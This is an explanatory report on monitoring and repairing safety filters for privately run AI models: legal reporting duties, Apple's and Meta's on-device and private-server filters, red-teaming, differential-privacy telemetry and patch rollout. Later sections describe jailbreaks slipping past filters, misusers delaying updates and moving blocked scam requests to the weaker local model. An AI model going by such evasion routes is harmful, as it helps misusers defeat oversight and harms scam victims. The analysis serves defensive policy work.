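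Images of child abuse are perhaps the clearest grounds for disclosure, because they are evidence of a crime against an identifiable child and a report can help investigators find that child. In November 2026 OpenAI added a detection tool and support for law-enforcement investigators, as announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. These measures protect fewer children if the images go to a server that cannot report anything.

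### What the law requires

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it. A provider that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A 2024 amendment extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and providers must preserve the contents of a report for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

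The same section states that it doesn't require a provider to monitor users or to search or scan for such material. The reason for this limit is partly constitutional. If the government compelled companies to search, courts might treat the companies as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment's limits to their searches.

A provider that can't read requests will therefore seldom have anything to report. The law doesn't specify whether a company has actual knowledge of an image when a classifier on a private server flags it but no person learns of it. If a disclosure exception let a reviewer see the image, the company would clearly have to report it and store a copy somewhere other than on a node that deletes everything. A company that builds an exception thus takes on legal duties that a company without one can largely avoid.

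Federal law allows a communications provider to give the authorities the contents of a message if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to.

The European Union's AI Act requires reports about harm rather than about suspicious users. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A general assistant on a phone usually isn't a high-risk system.

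Article 55 is more relevant to the large models behind such assistants. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It doesn't require them to read conversations, and a man's plan to kill his ex-wife isn't a serious incident until someone comes to harm. But keeping track of incidents does require more than waiting for a complaint. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers suggests sources they could use even with a private server, including police and media reports and information from users.

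California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break.

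A private server could meet these duties without telling anyone what the user wrote, because a check on the server can add a crisis line to the answer. The law doesn't require the operator to notify parents or the police. From July 2027, however, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, without any personal information. An operator that runs its chatbot on a private server would have to let at least that number leave the server, even if, like Meta, it had promised to keep its classifiers' verdicts private.

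## How does a provider find and fix failures in requests it cannot read?

An operator that counts its crisis referrals learns how often its filter acted, but not how often it missed a case. On an ordinary server, reviewers can find some of those misses later by searching the logs for conversations like one that went wrong. When the model runs on a private server or a phone, the provider has no logs to search, so it has to find failures another way and then send the fix to that server or phone.

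### The filters on a Mac

Apple's on-device filters run on hardware that the company does not observe. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reconstructs how Apple arranged them in macOS 27. Apple's licence bars reverse engineering, so Simon opened no model files and instead used a Mac's system log and a trace of which files the Mac read.

The Mac runs the main 20-billion-parameter model in one process and two 300-million-parameter safety models, a safety classifier and an image guard, in another. Their names suggest that the safety models screen the request before the main model answers it. The log also contains the names of a text sanitizer, a list of tokens that the main model may not output, and a configuration for checking answers. These names are decent evidence that the filters exist, but they don't show how often the filters catch anything.

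The safety models took up 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB of memory that Apple's models held just after a long request. They share memory with the user's browser and other apps, so Apple can't make them much bigger without annoying people. A server has room for a larger filter, which would probably recognise more of the subtle cases.

The on-device model's limits also provide some protection against misuse. According to Simon, Apple advises developers not to use it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, so it is a poor tool for breaking into a network. But Apple recommends it for refining text and for creative writing, and both are useful for writing scam letters. People can also misuse the model without an app, because anyone with macOS 27 can call it with a short terminal command.

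### Rules that Apple leaves to developers

Apps reach the on-device model through Apple's Foundation Models framework. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces Apple's main condition for using it, which is that developers agree to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and "to maintain reasonable guardrails supporting" them.

Apple's developer agreement of October 2025 extended those requirements to adapters, small add-ons that let developers fine-tune the model for a particular task (Apple, 2025). Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, so the agreement allowed adapters only for permitted purposes. Simon found that Apple then dropped developers' adapters in its 2026 systems but kept its own. He assumes the reason was compatibility, since each model update would break existing adapters, but the change also removed one way to undo the refusals. AppleMagazine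 reported that in June 2026 Apple gathered its AI terms into a new subsection of the agreement and revised the requirements for the framework.

These rules shift part of the monitoring to the developer, much as a zero-retention contract shifts it to the customer. A developer can program an app to check what its users type, which Apple can't see. This works for a homework app whose developer wants to keep children away from violent material. It fails when the developer is misusing the model, for example by selling an app that writes fake reviews. Apple could remove that app from its store, but only after testing it or hearing about it from somebody else.

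Users accept a separate set of terms, the *Apple Intelligence Usage Terms*, whose subjects include usage limits, unreasonable use, age restrictions and enforcement. Apple can enforce rules about the content of private requests only through the filter, so in practice it cannot enforce them on a request that gets past the filter.

### What Apple has measured

Because so much depends on the filters, the most useful error rates to know would be the share of harmful requests that the system answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Either rate alone can mislead, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

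Apple gives neither in its newest model report, from June 2026, and describes its safety work in a single paragraph. It keeps a taxonomy of sensitive content, trains the models to respect it in many languages, uses separate guardrail models for particular languages and employs human testers. Apple concludes that the latest models show "significant progress" in following its principles for responsible AI, but gives no figure.

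The quality gains in the report don't imply better safety. Overall satisfaction with the main server model's answers rose by about 36% relative to the 2025 model, and its score for following instructions rose by 21%. Apple's graders scored answers on following instructions, truthfulness and presentation, and a persuasive letter impersonating a bank could do well on instructions and presentation.

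Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, also describes content filtering and locale-specific evaluation as safeguards. In June 2026, Apple promised to publish updated evaluations in a new technical report later that summer.

### Substitutes for logs

Apple's testers can look for failures without seeing anyone's requests. They do this by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what it will do. Apple has native speakers refine these tests in the languages it supports. A filter trained mostly on English might miss a threat made in Finnish slang, and an English-speaking tester wouldn't think to try one.

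Human testers work slowly, so they can also use a language model to write *synthetic* test data, such as 1,000 versions of a request for a scam letter. These tests measure how often the filter fails on each kind of request, but not how often users make that kind of request. Suppose the filter misses 2% of requests for scams and 10% of requests for threats. If people ask for scams 20 times as often as threats, the filter lets through four times as many scams, so the failure rates alone don't show which repair is more urgent. An ordinary provider could find out from its logs how often users make each kind of request, whereas Apple has to guess or use one of the statistical methods described below.

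Red teams are also limited to the jailbreaks they can think of, and somebody will still think of another. Ordinary providers learn about new jailbreaks when people use them.

Apple also promises to improve its tools "with the help of user feedback". Feedback works well when a failure hurts the user, as when a summary insults her or an image tool gives her an offensive picture. It works badly for misuse, because the user got what he wanted. An engineer who relied on complaints would therefore keep loosening a filter, which could make it worse. For example, if a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 novelists and misses 1,000 scammers, and 5% of the novelists complain, the provider receives 50 complaints that the filter is too strict and none that it is too lenient.

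The victim of a scam may complain, but probably to the bank or the police, and she can't tell which model wrote the letter.

WhatsApp users can export reports that contain the request, the response and fingerprints of the safety models in use at the time. An engineer who received one with a complaint could identify the version that failed and repeat the test. Meta leaves these reports off by default, so the user must have turned them on beforehand.

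Outside researchers can also help, and the on-device model is convenient to test because they can send it as many prompts as they like, though Apple's terms may discourage some of them. In August 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum, under the title *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, whether his app could call the models through the new command-line tool. He quoted a legal notice in which users agree not to access Apple's models programmatically "except as expressly permitted". A researcher who wants to run 10,000 harmful prompts from a script might reasonably wonder whether the notice allows it.

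### How Apple learns what people ask for

Apple has published a method for learning about requests it can't read. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. Each device adds the noise itself before sending anything, so Apple never holds the true answers.

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes the general procedure. Once the user opts in, the device adds noise to the information, removes device identifiers and sends the result over an encrypted channel. Apple's servers drop network addresses and other metadata, then combine the reports into statistics. Apple used this procedure for keyboard and emoji suggestions long before Apple Intelligence. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a deployment that reaches hundreds of millions of users.

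In 2025 Apple explained how it applies the method to Genmoji. It asks randomly chosen participating devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, such as "cowboy hat". A device may give the true answer or a random one, such as a different fragment. Apple sets the share of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. It planned to extend the method to Image Playground, Writing Tools and several other features.

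Fragments are too short to capture what happens in a whole email, so Apple uses a different procedure for features such as summaries:

1. Apple has a language model write a large set of synthetic emails on many topics. One might propose a game of tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. It converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents features such as the language, topic and length.
3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in.
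4. Each device computes embeddings for a few of the user's recent emails and finds the synthetic one that comes closest.
5. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which synthetic emails devices chose most often overall.
6. Apple uses the popular ones to train or test its models. It can also vary them, for example by replacing tennis with football, and run another round.

The real emails never leave the device, and Apple gets a realistic test set for its summaries without anyone there reading a user's email.

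Apple designed these methods to improve quality, and the same design makes them weak tools against misuse. For Genmoji, Apple offers a mathematical guarantee that it won't discover rare prompts. If 40 people share a wording that gets past the filter, the guarantee protects them too. The email method can also miss misuse, because a device can only choose among the synthetic emails it receives. If none of them resembles a new kind of fraud, the device will match the fraud to the closest harmless message.

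### Why noisy reports miss rare misuse

A simplified version of the method shows how quickly it becomes unable to detect rare events. Suppose each device holds one yes-or-no fact, such as whether its filter blocked a request this week. The device reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4.

Let *p* be the true share of devices with a "yes" and *q* the share that report one. Then:

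*q* = (3/4)*p* + (1/4)(1 − *p*) = 1/4 + *p*/2

Apple observes *q* and can work backwards to *p*:

*p* = 2*q* − 1/2

If there are one million devices and the true rate is 1%, then 10,000 devices have a "yes". On average, 7,500 of them report it truthfully, and 247,500 of the other 990,000 devices falsely report "yes", for a total of 255,000. So *q* is 0.255, and the formula recovers the true rate of 1%. About 97% of the "yes" reports are false, so a single one reveals very little about the device that sent it.

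The estimate varies by chance. For *n* devices, the standard error of *q* is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), here about 0.00044. The formula for *p* doubles *q*, so it also doubles the error, to about 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. Apple would usually get an answer between 0.8% and 1.2%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, only ten of the million devices have a "yes", and together they add an average of five reports to the 250,000 that would arrive anyway. Chance alone moves that total up or down by about 430, so the provider cannot detect the five extra reports.

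More reports would help, but the number required grows very fast. For small *p*, the standard error of the estimate is about √(0.75/*n*). If Apple wants the true rate to be at least two standard errors above zero, it needs

*n* = 3/*p*²

A problem that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many reports:

| True rate | Affected devices per million | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
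| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 300 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 30 billion |

Without noise, about 400,000 reports would be enough for the last row.

Apple couldn't reach 30 billion answers by asking the same devices repeatedly without weakening users' privacy. If 300 million devices each answered 100 times with fresh noise, a device whose true answer was "yes" would send "yes" about 75 times, and any other device would send it about 25 times. Anyone who could group the answers by device could identify the true answers almost perfectly. Apple guards against this by strictly limiting the number of contributions from each user and attaching no identifiers to them. Its real settings differ from this example, but any system that adds noise on the device faces the same tradeoff.

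Real misuse would be even harder to measure, because the device has to detect it first. A filter that misses a request for a scam letter also reports "no" when Apple asks whether there was one. If 1 device in 100,000 were misused, a filter that wrongly flags 1 harmless device in 1,000 would produce 100 false cases for every real one, and collecting more reports would not separate them. People who plan to misuse a model can also choose not to opt in.

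A private server could count rare events more accurately by adding noise only to the total. With the same strength of protection as in the example, the total would typically be off by about one device, compared with about 870 when every device adds its own noise. The server's software would have to be trustworthy enough to hold the true answers temporarily, and it would still count only what its classifier detected.

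Noisy device reports are therefore a sensible way to discover that a filter mistakenly blocks 1% of ordinary requests, but they are nearly useless for detecting a few dozen people who have learned to bypass it.

### How fast a repair arrives

Once a provider knows about a failure, it must correct the model or filter and deliver the update, which is slowest on the user's own device. Apple ties the on-device model to its system releases, and it warned developers that an outdated adapter could make their app incompatible with the current model. The filters may be easier to replace. Because the safety models run in their own process, Simon concludes that Apple can update them without changing the main model, so a stricter filter could arrive as a smaller, separate download.

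Apple fixes faults in Private Cloud Compute's code by logging a new release and restarting nodes with it. Devices accept a release as soon as it is in the log, so Apple can deploy the fix before publishing the binary, which it has up to 90 days to do.

Meta has published more specific figures for the private servers behind WhatsApp's AI features:

| Part of Meta's system | How often Meta replaces it | When the old version stops working |
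|---|---|---|
| Base image (the operating system and core software) | Weekly | After some weeks |
| Models | As needed | After some months |
| Revocation list | Every 3 hours | After 24 hours |

To install an update, Meta starts new virtual machines with the new version, sends new traffic to them and shuts the old ones down. Phones do not connect to a machine whose software is past its expiry date, which prevents old versions from staying in use.

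The *revocation list*, meant for emergencies, names versions that phones must no longer trust. Every server has to present a current copy when a phone connects. If Meta discovers a dangerous fault, it can add the faulty version to the next list within three hours. A server can keep presenting the previous list for at most a day, until the list's signature expires. Meta writes elsewhere in the same white paper that it refreshes the lists daily, so the usual delay may be closer to a day than to three hours.

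Meta intended revocation for accidental releases and exploitable software. But the revocation list covers every kind of logged file, including models, their instructions and the thresholds for "integrity" checks, so Meta could also use it to withdraw a safety model that had stopped working. If Meta had no replacement ready, phones would refuse to connect and the feature would stop. Meta accepts that possibility for security flaws, and will consider switching Private Processing off if it can't fix one that weakens its guarantees.

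### Patching blind

A provider can still patch its software centrally without reading the requests that the software processes. If someone posts a new jailbreak on a public forum, for example, Apple's engineers can reproduce it on their own copy of the model, retrain the filter and install it on every node. The jailbreak then fails even for people whom Apple can't identify and whose attempts it never sees.

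OpenAI or Anthropic could search any logs they had kept for earlier uses of the jailbreak, but Apple has no such logs. Apple also can't monitor requests to see whether its fix works. If attackers get around the fix by changing two words, a conventional provider may notice within hours, but Apple has to wait until someone posts about it on a forum again.

Discovery is therefore likely to take much longer than delivery. In an invented example, a jailbreak works 1,000 times a day until the repair arrives, and engineers need one day to write the repair. A provider that can read requests notices the jailbreak after one day, while one that can't hears about it after 30. With an on-device model, 10% of the devices that still lack the update install it each day. This gradual rollout allows as many successful jailbreaks as leaving every device exposed for another ten days.

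| Where the model runs | Days to discover | Days to write the repair | Days to deliver | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Private server | 30 | 1 | 1 | 32,000 |
| User's device | 30 | 1 | 10 | 41,000 |

On these numbers, Apple would gain far more from a better red team than from faster updates. Discovering the jailbreak after 10 days instead of 30 would prevent 20,000 harmful answers from the private server, while delivering the update instantly would prevent only 1,000.

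The last row is also too optimistic, because it assumes that misusers install updates like everyone else. Misusers who know that the next update will close a loophole have a reason to delay it, which they can do on their own devices but not on a server.

But a server patch protects people only from requests that reach the server, and most easy misuse probably never gets there. A scammer whose request starts to fail on Private Cloud Compute can give the same task to the model on his Mac. That model is weaker, and its filters may have the same flaw until he chooses to update them.
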